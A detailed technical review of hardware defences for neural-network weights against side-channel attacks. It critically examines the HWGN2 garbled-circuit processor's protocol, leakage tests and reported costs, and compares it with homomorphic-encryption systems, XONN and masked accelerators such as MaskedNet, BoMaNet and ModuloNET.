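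Hashemi and colleagues count each exchange as one oblivious transfer (OT) interaction, although in the ordinary protocol only the user's input bits need oblivious transfer. The largest network has 2,345 instructions and needs one interaction for each, plus two for the input and output labels. This adds up to 2,347, but they report 2,346.

In their description of the protocol flow, Hashemi and colleagues write that in the second step the vendor sends the encoding labels and the user garbles the input with them. A user who received both labels for every input bit could mount the same attack as on a reused circuit. Elsewhere, Hashemi and colleagues prevent this by having the user choose one label per bit through oblivious transfer.

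The fifth step is a problem for the user's privacy. The vendor knows both labels of every wire, so it can work out from a returned label whether the wire carries a 0 or a 1. In the first AND gates of a multiplier, the output equals the input bit wherever the weight bit is 1, so the vendor can read that input bit. Hashemi and colleagues state that the vendor learns nothing about the input, but they mention no way of disguising the returned labels. The device could keep the labels instead, which would take more memory.

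In the second mode, the vendor sends the complete program at once, which leaves only two interactions. The device must then store all the instructions, so it uses more than fifty times as many LUTs as the unprotected processor. In the first mode, it is about the same size as that processor because it holds only one instruction and does not need a scheduler to order the gates. The vendor can also choose a setting in between by sending groups of gates.

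In the first mode, the user never has the netlist or all of the garbled tables at once. Hashemi and colleagues count this as a strength, but it adds little protection against a curious user, who can record everything the vendor sends even if the instruction memory is erased. If the garbling is sound, keeping the recorded material does no harm, and the two modes are equally secure.

As a further precaution, the device in the conference version processes the gates at the network's input one after another, even though it can evaluate four gates in parallel. The order would not matter in an ordinary garbled circuit, but Hashemi and colleagues write that processing these gates all at once "might result in the side-channel leakages due to the secret collision". They do not explain what a secret collision is.

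### What the size of the program reveals

Private function evaluation leaves the size of the function visible, and in HWGN2 that size is the number of instructions. In the first mode, the user can learn it by counting the exchanges with the vendor, and in both modes a longer program takes longer to run. In the conference version, the largest network takes 3.25 seconds in the first mode, and a very small one takes 31 milliseconds.

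Size can also reveal something about the kind of network. Hashemi and colleagues built a second version of the largest network with binary weights and XNOR gates. It has the same layers, but 1,629 instructions instead of 2,345, and takes 2.31 seconds instead of 3.25. A user who knows or guesses the layout could tell the two versions apart by their running time. The vendor could prevent this by adding instructions that do nothing, but that would increase running time and communication. Hashemi and colleagues do not report testing this.

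### The leakage tests

Hashemi and colleagues ran HWGN2 on an Artix-7 FPGA. They recorded the chip's power use and placed a 0.2 mm probe over its front to record its electromagnetic emissions. In the preprint, they slowed the clock to 1.5 MHz to get detailed traces. At that speed, the largest network took at least 3.25 seconds per classification, so two million recordings would have taken about 75 days. They instead used a much smaller network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and ten outputs. It has 3,995 weights and runs in 312 milliseconds, which cuts the recording time to about a week.

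The conference version gives different conditions for the same tests:

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 1.5 MHz | 12.5 MHz |
| Oscilloscope samples per second | 127.5 million | 12.5 billion |
| Samples per clock cycle, as reported | 85 | 8,100 |
| Samples per clock cycle, calculated | 85 | 1,000 |
| Time per classification | 312 ms | 31 ms |
| Samples per classification, calculated | about 40 million | about 390 million |

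The preprint's numbers are consistent with each other, but in the conference version, the sampling rate and clock frequency give 1,000 samples per cycle instead of the reported 8,100.

All of these tests used TVLA. Hashemi and colleagues first compared HWGN2 in its one-instruction mode with Plasma, the unprotected open-source MIPS processor from which they developed it. With 10,000 power traces, half of them for the fixed input, Plasma's t-score went beyond ±4.5 and HWGN2's did not. Plasma's result shows that the equipment could detect leakage from a processor that handles plain values.

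They then recorded two million traces for each test, one million for each type of input. The eight tests covered power and electromagnetic emissions in both modes, with ordinary and binary weights. In all of them, the t-scores stayed within ±4.5. With a million traces in each set, the expected score reaches 4.5 when the two averages differ by about 0.6% of the noise's standard deviation, compared with 9% for 5,000 traces in each set. The longer tests could therefore detect a leak about 14 times weaker.

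Both versions of the HWGN2 paper print the t-score formula with the numbers of traces squared. This is probably a misprint, because with a million traces in each set, the formula would make every score a thousand times too large, and noise alone would cause a failure.

The results are also oddly clean. A complete run in the preprint has about 40 million points, so around 270 should cross the threshold by chance even if the chip does not leak. Hashemi and colleagues report none. They may have tested only a short part of each run, but they do not say so.

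### What the tests say about the weights

Hashemi and colleagues varied the user's input but not the network. Their tests are still relevant to the weights, because correlation power analysis targets values that combine a known input with a secret weight. If the chip handled such values in the clear, its average power use would probably differ between the fixed and random inputs. The tests found no such difference, which is evidence that a simple attack of this kind would fail.

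However, the tests cannot detect leakage that depends on the network alone. If one instruction always draws more power than the others, it does so at the same moment for fixed and random inputs, so the two averages rise equally and the t-score does not change. Hashemi and colleagues do not report either of two tests that could detect such leakage. The first would test the weights directly by running two networks with the same layout but different weights on the same inputs. The second would test the hidden layout by comparing two networks with different layers but programs of equal length.

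It also matters whether each trace came from a fresh garbling. In the preprint, Hashemi and colleagues write that the vendor must generate a new garbled function "for each user/a set of inputs", but they do not say whether they did this when collecting the traces. This passage is not in the conference version.

If they garbled the circuit afresh for each run, every wire carried a new random label each time, whether the input was fixed or random. The two sets of traces should then look the same on any chip that follows the protocol, so the test mainly checks for implementation mistakes. One difference should remain, because the fixed input always gives the same answer while random inputs give various answers. If the chip itself decoded the result, a test that covered the end of the run could detect this difference, which would be harmless because the user is supposed to learn the answer.

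If every trace used the same garbled circuit, the fixed input would put the same labels on the wires in every run, while random inputs would make many wires switch between their two labels. Two random 128-bit labels differ by about six in their number of ones, and this kind of difference shows up in a chip's power use. A setup that detected leakage from Plasma with 10,000 traces would very likely have detected it here with two million. The results are therefore easier to explain if each trace used a freshly garbled circuit. In that case, they don't show whether a device would be secure if its vendor reused circuits to save effort.

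The tests also used a very small network. Hashemi and colleagues argue that it can represent a larger one because HWGN2 executes instructions one after another and neural networks are repetitive. The largest network has about 730 times as many weights. In an unprotected chip, an attacker could average over the additional repetitions, but fresh random labels would make this averaging useless. The argument is sound if the garbling works as intended, so it is not separate evidence that the garbling works.

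TVLA also compares only averages. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) show in *Beyond TVLA* that it can therefore miss leakage from a neural network. They examined a small network protected by shuffling and replaced the t-test with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the complete distributions of the two sets of measurements. They set its threshold so that false alarms would be as rare as with the t-test's usual limit of 4.5. The new test found leakage at moments where the t-test had found none. They then used two of these moments in a correlation power analysis that recovered the exponent byte of a weight despite the shuffling.

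Garbling protects the weights differently from shuffling, so this attack does not apply to HWGN2. But it shows that a protected neural network's t-score can stay within ±4.5 at a moment that helps an attacker. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* contrasts TVLA with evaluations that measure how often an attack succeeds or how many guesses it needs on average.

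### Looking for the layers

The t-tests could not show whether the network's layout stays hidden, so Hashemi and colleagues also compared traces by eye. They used a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of six, five and five neurons, and ten outputs. Batina and colleagues had published a trace from an ATmega328P running a network with the same hidden layers, and the layers and neurons are visible in it. Hashemi and colleagues recorded 100,000 electromagnetic traces and show one for HWGN2, chosen at random, beside the published trace and one from the unprotected Plasma processor.

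In the Plasma trace, each layer starts at a recognisable point and the sigmoid activation functions appear as peaks. The HWGN2 trace has no such regular pattern. Hashemi and colleagues describe the ATmega328P as a MIPS chip, but it is an AVR chip. Plasma is therefore the better comparison, since HWGN2 is a modified version of it.

However, a single trace is weak evidence. If the vendor garbles the program afresh for every run, the labels change but the operations stay in the same order, so an attacker can align many traces and average them. Averaging cancels the random effects of the labels and leaves whatever is common to all runs. Hashemi and colleagues had enough traces to try this, but do not report doing so. An attacker could also train a classifier to find patterns that are hard to see.

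### Can the operations show in a trace?

Hashemi and colleagues write that the device converts each garbled instruction into operations and sends these to the arithmetic unit. If a program contains two additions, the vendor might garble the first as 9C41 and the second as 07E2. The two strings have nothing visible in common, so fetching them looks different in a trace. But the device looks both up in the mapping, and the arithmetic unit performs the same operation twice.

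Hashemi and colleagues explain the irregular traces in one sentence. They say that encrypting the instructions makes the device treat two instructions as different "although the generated OP [operation] corresponding to them is the same". They add that the vendor garbles both the instructions and the mapping, and that the user does not have the key to decrypt them.

This explains why two additions can look different when the device fetches them, but not why they should look different in the arithmetic unit. Also, if the device can use the mapping to get from a garbled instruction to the right operation, it needs no decryption key, and a user who can read the chip's memory could do the same. Someone with only a probe could practise on a device of the same type, learn what each operation looks like in a trace, and try to read the program from the sequence of operations.

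Whether this would work depends on which operations the device performs. In the usual garbled processor, the vendor garbles the gates of the processor itself, and the program is a secret input. The device evaluates the same public circuit for every instruction, whether it is an addition or a comparison, so its operations reveal nothing about the program. This takes a lot of computation, because the device must evaluate the gates of an entire processor for each instruction.

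HWGN2, as Hashemi and colleagues describe it, works differently because one instruction represents four gates of the network. The chip's size fits this reading, since in one-instruction mode it needs only two LUTs and 23 flip-flops more than Plasma. That leaves almost no room for a circuit that hashes labels, and they do not describe one. The processor could compute the hashes in software, but this would take many instructions per gate.

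If the operations reach the arithmetic unit in the clear, the proof for universal circuits does not apply to the layout, which would then stay secret only as long as nobody can distinguish the operations in a trace. The weights would be better protected than the layout, provided they enter the computation only as wire labels.

Slides from the fault-attack workshop FDTC (2024) describe a later experiment, a laser attack on a garbled network running on a MIPS design. The attacker aims to make activation functions pass values through unchanged. The slides list the codes in the processor's function register, 000011 for subtraction and 000101 for OR. The attack suggests that the register holds a readable operation code while the chip runs, which gives some reason for concern about HWGN2. However, the slides do not show that the same code can be read from a power trace of HWGN2, because the target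 was a different FPGA, a Kintex-7 at 200 MHz, and a laser changes data instead of measuring it.

### No independent replication so far

As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a repeat of the leakage tests. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) cites HWGN2 but applies TVLA to its own defence, which shuffles computations on Google's Edge TPU. *Double Strike* (2026) also cites HWGN2, but attacks countermeasures based on approximate computation.

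Hashemi, Forte and Ganji (2025), three of the four researchers behind HWGN2, continue the work in *GuardianMPC*. They present a system for garbled neural networks on FPGAs that protects against malicious parties, including those who hide a backdoor in a trained network. They report that the part of the computation that must wait for the user's input runs up to 13.44 times faster than in comparable software.

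## What garbling costs in logic, memory, communication and time

To protect a neural network by garbling, the vendor has to produce and send the garbled circuit, and the device has to receive, store and evaluate it. Hashemi and colleagues measured the device's share of this work for HWGN2 with their largest test network, which recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and ten outputs, for a total of 2,910,208 weights. An Artix-7 FPGA running at 20 MHz evaluated the network, and a desktop computer with a 3.6 GHz Intel processor acted as the garbler.

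The preprint compares HWGN2 with Plasma, the unprotected processor it comes from, and with three other garbled systems. GarbledCPU evaluates a garbled processor on an FPGA, *ReDCrypt* runs garbled networks on cloud servers with FPGA accelerators, and TinyGarble2 is software for ordinary processors. All figures are as Hashemi and colleagues report them:

| | LUTs | Flip-flops | OT interactions | Time | Data |
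|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma, unprotected | 1,773 | 1,255 | none | not reported | none |
| HWGN2, one instruction at a time | 1,775 | 1,278 | 2,346 | 3.25 s | 12.39 MB |
| HWGN2, all instructions at once | 94,701 | 52,534 | 2 | 0.68 s | 619 MB |
| GarbledCPU | 21,229 | 22,035 | 2 | 1.74 s | not reported |
| ReDCrypt | 111,000 | 84,000 | 2 | 0.63 s | 5,520 MB |
| TinyGarble2 | software | software | one per part of the circuit | 9.1 s | 7.16 MB |

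The HWGN2 rows leave out the garbler because only the evaluator is on the chip. The vendor's computer produced all the garbled instructions and labels before the measurement started. Omitting this work is reasonable for a vendor who garbles in advance, but with half-gates the garbler computes four hashes per AND gate, twice as many as the evaluator. Hashemi and colleagues also give no running time for Plasma, so the slowdown from garbling cannot be calculated from the table.

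### Interactions and megabytes

The one-instruction mode adds almost no logic to Plasma. The full-program mode, which stores all 2,345 instructions at once, needs 53 times as many LUTs and 42 times as many flip-flops as Plasma. It is almost five times as fast as the one-instruction mode.

Hashemi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between hardware and communication, but they use "communication" in two senses. When they write that the small device comes "at the price of communication overhead", they mean the number of interactions. They later recommend the same mode for applications in which communication is the bottleneck, and there they mean the number of megabytes sent, which is 50 times smaller in this mode.

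The chip probably spends most of the 3.25 seconds waiting. For the leakage tests, Hashemi and colleagues slowed the clock from 20 MHz to 1.5 MHz and write that this made the running time "3.25 to 4.73 seconds". If they mean that it rose from 3.25 to 4.73 seconds, a clock 13 times slower made the run only 46% longer. Both times are consistent with the chip computing for about 0.12 seconds at 20 MHz and spending the other 3.13 seconds on exchanges with the garbler, at 1.3 milliseconds per exchange.

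On a real network connection, an exchange takes much longer than 1.3 milliseconds. Suppose a camera in a customer's home uses HWGN2, and a message to the vendor's server and back takes 20 milliseconds. In the one-instruction mode, the camera must wait for the vendor after every instruction, so 2,346 interactions take at least 47 seconds. In the full-program mode, it waits only twice but has to download 619 MB:

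| | One instruction at a time | All instructions at once |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for replies | 46.9 s | 0.04 s |
| Data transfer at 100 megabits per second | 1.0 s | 49.5 s |
| Data transfer at 1,000 megabits per second | 0.1 s | 5.0 s |

On the slower connection, both modes take about 50 seconds per image. Hashemi and colleagues write that the protocol stays fast over links with long delays because Yao's protocol has a constant number of rounds. The number of rounds is constant in the full-program mode, but in the one-instruction mode it grows with the length of the program.

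The vendor could also send instructions in groups, but Hashemi and colleagues report costs only for the two extremes. If the hardware grows in proportion to the number of stored instructions, each instruction takes about 40 LUTs. A device that receives 100 at a time would then have about 5,700 LUTs and need 26 interactions, or half a second of waiting. This looks like a better compromise than either extreme, although nobody has measured it.

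The camera also needs new garbled material for every image. At one image per minute, it would use 891 GB a day in the full-program mode and 18 GB in the one-instruction mode. The vendor could deliver full programs in advance, such as overnight, and leave only the oblivious transfer for later, but a 64 GB memory card holds enough material for only 103 images. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023), a review of methods for running networks on private data, lists storage, computation and communication as overheads that have limited the use of these methods.

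### The savings over ReDCrypt

Hashemi and colleagues report in their abstract that HWGN2 uses up to 62.5 times less logic and 66 times less memory than earlier systems. Both figures compare ReDCrypt's LUTs and flip-flops with those of HWGN2's slower one-instruction mode. The preprint's introduction attributes them to the full-program mode, and the evaluation mentions them together with that mode's speed. The full-program mode is nearly as fast as ReDCrypt, but it uses only about 1.2 times fewer LUTs and 1.6 times fewer flip-flops.

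The comparison with GarbledCPU has the same problem. The one-instruction mode uses one-twelfth as many LUTs as GarbledCPU but takes almost twice as long. The full-program mode is 2.6 times faster than GarbledCPU but uses 4.5 times as many LUTs.

ReDCrypt's FPGA also has a different role from HWGN2's chip, which is the evaluator in the user's device. Hashemi and colleagues describe the FPGA as a garbling core, so it sits with the vendor in the cloud. The figures for ReDCrypt cover one unit that multiplies and adds 32-bit numbers. A cloud provider can use a large FPGA for garbling, so its size is weak evidence of how small an evaluator can be.

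GarbledCPU is more closely related, and part of its overhead comes from hiding the program. *ARM2GC* (2019), a framework based on a garbled ARM processor, avoids encrypting and transferring any gate whose output does not depend on private data. If both parties know the program, this removes the gates that handle its instructions. A vendor who wants to hide the network's layout cannot use this optimization, because the program is then private data.

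"Memory" in these comparisons means flip-flops. Each stores one bit, so the 52,534 flip-flops of the full-program mode hold less than 7 kilobytes, while the garbled material takes up 619 MB. The rest must be in other memory or stream through the chip, but Hashemi and colleagues report neither. They also do not say which Artix-7 model they used for the timing. The XC7A100T used in the leakage tests has only 63,400 LUTs, too few for the full-program version of this network, but a larger model in the family has enough.

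### Is there enough data for the network?

With half-gates, an AND gate takes 32 bytes and an XOR gate takes none, so dividing the total data by 32 bytes gives an upper limit on the number of AND gates. Dividing that limit by the number of multiplications gives the average number of AND gates available for each multiplication. In a fully connected network, such as the one above, each weight is used in exactly one multiplication, so the number of multiplications equals the number of weights.

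*XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019) lists 791 MB for DeepSecure, a software system that garbles the entire network, on a small convolutional network. Calculated from the layer sizes, one inference on that network takes 91,000 multiplications. Hashemi and colleagues also tested HWGN2 on a smaller fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 118,016 weights.

| | Data | Multiplications | AND gates per multiplication |
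|---|---|---|---|
| HWGN2, large network, one instruction at a time | 12.39 MB | 2,910,208 | 0.13 |
| HWGN2, large network, all at once | 619 MB | 2,910,208 | 6.6 |
| HWGN2, small network, one instruction at a time | 2.95 MB | 118,016 | 0.78 |
| HWGN2, small network, all at once | 148 MB | 118,016 | 39 |
| TinyGarble2, large network | 7.16 MB | 2,910,208 | 0.08 |
| ReDCrypt, large network | 5,520 MB | 2,910,208 | 59 |
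| DeepSecure, convolutional network | 791 MB | 91,000 | 272 |

An 8-bit multiplication takes the equivalent of roughly 40 to 90 full AND gates, depending on how many bits of the product the circuit keeps, because each of the 64 gates for the partial products counts as only half a gate. ReDCrypt's figure of 59 is in this range but would be too low for the 32-bit numbers on which its hardware figures are based. DeepSecure's 272 also covers activation functions and may reflect wider numbers.

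HWGN2's figures for the large network are far too low. In the one-instruction mode, they give 4.3 bytes of data per weight, but a single wire label takes 16 bytes. The shortfall may be greater, since Hashemi and colleagues mention row reduction and free-XOR but not half-gates. Without half-gates, each AND gate would take 48 bytes, and all of HWGN2's values would fall by a third.

*Garbled Neural Networks are Practical* (Ball, Carmer and colleagues, 2019) describes a more efficient method that garbles arithmetic circuits, in which a wire carries a number instead of a bit. Depending on the network, this is up to 100 times more efficient than straightforward Boolean garbling, but only about 40% more efficient than DeepSecure, which already includes many optimisations. HWGN2 garbles ordinary Boolean gates, so this method cannot explain its low traffic.

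The times raise similar doubts. At 20 MHz, 0.68 seconds is 13.6 million clock cycles, or fewer than five per weight. An unprotected processor would need about as many just to load a weight and an input, multiply them and add the product to a sum. Hashemi and colleagues state that HWGN2 processes garbled instructions and inputs 32 bits at a time. At that width, reading 619 MB would take at least 7.7 seconds. Perhaps the 0.68 seconds exclude loading the data, but Hashemi and colleagues mention excluding only the time taken to generate the data.

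Their description accounts for some of the traffic. The netlist for the large network has 9,380 gates, which would take up about 300 kilobytes. In the one-instruction mode, the vendor also sends the mapping that the device needs to interpret each instruction. The 12.39 MB works out at 5.3 kilobytes per instruction. The four gates in an instruction would take up only 128 bytes of that, so the mapping could account for the rest. The 12.39 MB is therefore plausible if the device evaluates the 9,380-gate netlist once.

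But to cover 2.9 million weights, the device would have to run a netlist of that size many times, for example once for each neuron. The vendor would then have to send fresh garbled tables for every pass, and the traffic would be thousands of times larger than the netlist. Reusing the same tables would keep the traffic small, but the device would see both labels on many wires, and the protection would fail as described for reused circuits. Hashemi and colleagues do not say that HWGN2 reuses tables, and they do not explain how the weights reach the device.

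They also do not explain why the full-program mode needs 50 times as much data as the one-instruction mode for both networks, even though sending a garbled circuit in one piece should not make it larger. It is also odd that, in both modes, the large network needs only 4.2 times as much data as the small one despite having 25 times as many weights. TinyGarble2's figure is just as low as HWGN2's, so the cause could be a circuit description that both tests shared.

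Until someone resolves this, ReDCrypt and DeepSecure give safer estimates of what a fully garbled network of this size would need. It would need 5.5 GB per inference at ReDCrypt's rate and about 25 GB at DeepSecure's.

### Comparison with homomorphic encryption

A vendor can also keep the weights on its own server and still not see the user's data. Two systems, MiniONN and Gazelle, do this with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In Gazelle, the user's device encrypts its data and sends them to the server, which multiplies them by the weights without decrypting them. The server then subtracts random numbers from the encrypted result and sends it back. The device decrypts this result, which is meaningless without the server's random numbers. A garbled circuit adds those numbers back and computes the activation function, and the next layer begins in the same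 way.

A probe on the user's device would not find the weights, because they never leave the server. All the systems in this comparison ran the small fully connected network, except that Riazi and colleagues trained a binary version for XONN and adjusted the layer widths to match the others' accuracy of 97.6%:

| | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|
| MiniONN | 1.04 s | 15.8 MB |
| Gazelle | 0.09 s | 0.5 MB |
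| XONN | 0.13 s | 4.29 MB |
| HWGN2, one instruction at a time | 0.79 s | 2.95 MB |
| HWGN2, all instructions at once | 0.14 s | 148 MB |

Gazelle is faster and sends less data than either the full-program mode or the one-instruction mode. It sends about 300 times less data than the full-program mode, and compared with the one-instruction mode it is almost nine times faster and sends about six times less. Hashemi and colleagues suggest the full-program mode for applications with tight time limits, because its speed is similar to Gazelle's, and the one-instruction mode where data volume is the problem.

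Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since HWGN2 runs on an FPGA and the others run in software. HWGN2's device is also much simpler than a computer that can handle homomorphic encryption. Gazelle's figures are slightly flattering too because, as Riazi and colleagues point out, its implementation omits a step that keeps the encrypted results from revealing information about the weights. They estimate that adding this step would increase the time for a larger digit-recognition network from 0.81 seconds to between 1.16 and 1.27 seconds.

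Unlike the other three systems, HWGN2 aims to hide the network's layout. It could also work with a stock of circuits delivered in advance, although the user's input labels would still have to come from the vendor or from special hardware. But in the one-instruction mode, the vendor's server has to be online throughout the inference. A vendor who accepts this can leave the weights on the server and use a system like Gazelle, which needs roughly one exchange per layer instead of one for every four gates.

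### What binary weights save

Since XOR gates are free, a network that uses mostly XOR takes little computation and communication to garble. In a binary network, every weight is either +1 or −1, and so is every value passed between layers. The circuit stores +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as 0. Multiplying two such numbers gives +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, which is what an XNOR gate computes. XNOR is XOR followed by NOT, so it is free as well.

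A neuron then adds up its products. If it has n inputs and p of the XNOR gates output 1, the sum is 2p − n. For the inputs +1, −1, −1, +1 and the weights +1, +1, −1, −1, the XNOR gates output 1, 0, 1, 0. So p is 2 and the sum is 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, the same as adding the products directly.

Counting the ones takes a tree of adders, and with free-XOR a one-bit adder needs one AND gate. Counting n bits takes slightly fewer than n of these adders, so a binary weight needs about one AND gate instead of the dozens that an 8-bit multiplication needs. The activation function only has to compare the sum with a threshold.

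The first layer needs more resources because the user's data are usually not binary. Riazi and colleagues compute its sums by oblivious transfer, in which the user's device offers two messages and the vendor's weight bit determines which one the vendor receives. For an input x, the device picks a random number r and offers x − r and −x − r. If x is 7 and r is 20, the vendor receives −13 if its weight is +1 and −27 if its weight is −1. Adding r would give the product, 7 or −7, but the vendor does not know r and the device does not know which message the vendor received. Each side adds up its numbers for the whole neuron, and a garbled circuit combines the two sums. By Riazi and colleagues' formulas, a neuron with 784 8-bit inputs requires about 201 kilobytes if the parties garble everything, and 1.4 kilobytes with this method.

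Binary weights usually reduce accuracy, and Riazi and colleagues make up for this by using more neurons. The binary version of the small network reaches 97.10% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for the original. To match the original, they made the hidden layers 1.75 times as wide and then removed the neurons that contributed least. For the convolutional network, they made the layers four times as wide and still reached 98.64% instead of 98.95%. Even so, XONN needed 38.28 MB for the convolutional network, about 21 times less than DeepSecure.

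The savings in HWGN2 are much smaller. With binary weights, the large network takes 29% less time and needs 22% less data, or 9.71 MB. If multiplications made up most of the garbled program, as they should in a network with 2.9 million weights, replacing them with free gates would save far more.

The 9.71 MB figure is also hard to reconcile with the amount of data that counting requires. One AND gate for each of 2.9 million weights would take about 93 MB. XONN's largest version of the fully connected network has 512 neurons in each hidden layer and about 670,000 weights, less than a quarter of HWGN2's number. It needs 15.62 MB, even with the method that reduces the data needed for the first layer.

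### The cost of not trusting the vendor

These figures all assume an honest-but-curious vendor. Protecting the user against a malicious vendor requires cut-and-choose, which uses many garbled copies of the network. Hashemi and colleagues take the number of copies from a protocol by Yehuda Lindell, in which 40 copies limit the chance of successful cheating to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

In Lindell's protocol, the evaluator tosses a coin for each copy to decide whether to open it or run it. To open a copy, the garbler reveals how it was made, so the evaluator can check every gate. If the evaluator opens a corrupt copy, it catches the garbler. If it runs even one correct copy alongside the corrupt ones, the outputs can differ, and the protocol then lets the evaluator obtain the right result. The garbler therefore succeeds only if the evaluator opens every correct copy and runs every corrupt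 one. With 40 copies, that is one of 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes.

HWGN2 cannot easily open a copy in this sense, because the garbled program contains the network's layout, which the vendor wants to hide from the user. A public universal circuit would avoid this problem. Hashemi and colleagues' device only compares the outputs of 40 copies, which is a weaker check than inspecting the gates, so the 2⁻⁴⁰ limit does not automatically apply to it.

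Comparing the outputs adds two LUTs and finding the majority adds ten, a negligible share of the device's total of 1,787. Hashemi and colleagues list no additional flip-flops, so the device presumably keeps earlier results in the processor's ordinary memory.

The number of interactions, however, grows with the number of copies. With 41 copies, the large network needs 96,186 interactions, so one image would take 32 minutes over the camera's 20-millisecond connection. In the full-program mode, the wait would be short, but the vendor would have to send about 25 GB. Repeated use requires more copies, because each inference is another chance to cheat. To keep the overall risk the same over t inferences, the vendor has to prepare log₂ t more copies each time, or about 20 more for a million inferences.

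Hashemi and colleagues measured this version on LeNet, an early convolutional network for recognising digits:

| | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGarble2 | 291 s | 72.75 MB |
| HWGN2 | 39.12 s | 93.02 MB |
| HWGN2 with binary weights | 26.43 s | 61.83 MB |

HWGN2 is seven times faster than TinyGarble2 here but sends 28% more data. Hashemi and colleagues do not report LeNet results with an honest-but-curious vendor, so the table does not show the overhead of the additional protection. The data volume is again surprisingly low. Dividing 93.02 MB among 41 copies leaves 2.3 MB for each, enough for about 71,000 AND gates, but the original LeNet performs more than 300,000 multiplications per image.

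## Secret sharing inside one chip: masked neural-network accelerators

Much of the overhead of garbling comes from the exchange between two parties, since the vendor has to send new material for every inference. Masking uses the basic idea of multi-party computation, that no party ever holds a complete secret, but puts all the parties on one chip. Each party is a separate part of the circuit and works on its own random share of the data.

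### Computing on shares

To mask a secret bit x, the chip draws a random bit r and stores r and x ⊕ r. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever x is, so measuring one of them reveals nothing about x. Their XOR is x, so the chip must not compute it before the end.

XOR gates are easy to mask. If a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b = b₀ ⊕ b₁, one part of the circuit computes a₀ ⊕ b₀ and the other computes a₁ ⊕ b₁. The results are valid shares of a ⊕ b, and neither part needs anything from the other. An AND gate is harder because the product has four terms:

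a AND b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The two middle terms combine shares from both parts. If the circuit XORs the first two terms, it gets a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁), which is a₀b. This value is always 0 if b is 0 but 1 half the time if b is 1, so the average power at that moment reveals b. To avoid this, the circuit starts with a fresh random bit r and XORs the four terms into it one at a time. Every intermediate result then contains r, and the output shares are r and r ⊕ ab.

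Real hardware may not follow this order, because signals reach a gate at slightly different times. If r arrives late, the gate briefly outputs a₀b before it settles on the right value. This brief output, called a glitch, can leak b even though the circuit is correct in theory. Designers therefore put flip-flops between the gates to hold early signals until the late ones arrive, which adds area and clock cycles.

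### Masking order

A chip that splits each secret into two shares uses first-order masking. Masking of order d splits each secret into at least d + 1 shares, so that an attacker who observes any d values in the circuit learns nothing about the secret.

A one-bit example shows the limit of first-order protection. Suppose a chip handles both shares of x at the same moment and its power use grows with the number of ones. If x is 0, the shares are 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, so there are either zero or two ones. If x is 1, there is always exactly one. The average is one in both cases, so a t-test on averages finds no difference. But the measurements vary only when x is 0. A second-order attack exploits this by squaring each measurement's distance from the average before looking for a correlation.

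In ordinary multi-party computation, d + 1 parties can keep a secret as long as no more than d of them collude. On a chip, a single probe picks up signals from all the parties at once. Masking therefore relies on noise to make the shares hard to combine, whereas a garbled-circuit evaluator never holds the second label that an attacker would need to combine with the first.

### From MaskedNet to ModuloNET

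*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presented the first neural-network hardware with a defence against power analysis. Its network recognises handwritten digits and has binary weights, 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. A tree of adders sums as many as 1,024 values at once.

For these sums, Dubey and colleagues used arithmetic masking, which splits a pixel value a into r and a − r. The adder tree sums each set of shares separately. In cryptography, such a subtraction usually wraps around at a fixed number, but in an ordinary neural network the result can be negative, and its sign leaks information about a. If r is a random number from 0 to 255, a − r is positive 78% of the time when a is 200 but only 20% of the time when a is 50. They therefore computed the sign in a circuit designed to draw the same power for either result, an approach called hiding.

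An attack succeeded after about 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but the same first-order attacks failed with 100,000 traces when the random numbers were on. This is weaker evidence of protection for the adders, because an attack on the adder registers had needed 40,000 to 45,000 traces even in the unprotected design. The hidden sign bit became detectable at about 40,000 traces. A second-order attack on the activation function took only 3,700 traces, on a test board with little noise.

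The abstract gives the overhead as 2.8 times the latency and 2.3 times the area, but the detailed results differ. The number of clock cycles rises from 3,192 to 7,248, a factor of 2.3. LUTs increase by a factor of 2.7 and flip-flops by a factor of 1.8.

The same three researchers then masked every operation in *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020). They broke the additions down into XOR and AND gates and masked each gate, which removed the sign problem. Their network is almost the same, with 1,010 neurons per hidden layer, but it uses a single adder for all sums.

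With its flip-flops, this masked adder takes 100 clock cycles to deliver a 20-bit sum. Each addition for a neuron needs the previous sum, so the chip works on 101 neurons in turn and stores their unfinished sums. This storage and its control logic account for two-thirds of the additional LUTs. The output layer has only ten neurons, too few to fill the 101 places, which explains nearly all of the remaining delay. Dubey and colleagues report 3.5% more latency, although their rounded cycle counts, 2.85 and 2.94 million, give about 3%. LUTs and flip-flops together increase from 2,958 to 17,457, which matches the reported factor of 5.9.

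Dubey and colleagues recorded two million traces over a week, 28 terabytes of data in all. The t-scores stayed within ±4.5 except at the start, while the chip was processing the input layer. They attribute the larger scores there to the input pixels, which the chip loads unmasked and which the attacker knows anyway. That is plausible, but a t-test cannot distinguish harmless leakage of the input from leakage of a weight at the same moment. The first layer is also the easiest to attack, since the attacker chooses its inputs.

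*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem by testing a version that masks all pixels first and then reads only the shares. Its t-scores for the input layer stayed within the limits. The paper also changed the network itself so that masking needs less hardware and fewer random bits. All sums in the network wrap around at a fixed number, as in cryptography, so there is no sign to leak and arithmetic masking works. A 15-bit adder with masked gates takes about 716 LUTs, 788 flip-flops and 45 random bits per cycle. Arithmetic masking needs only a second ordinary adder of five to ten LUTs and 15 random bits. The chip still needs masked gates for activation functions and for choosing the answer, and extra circuits to convert between the two kinds of share.

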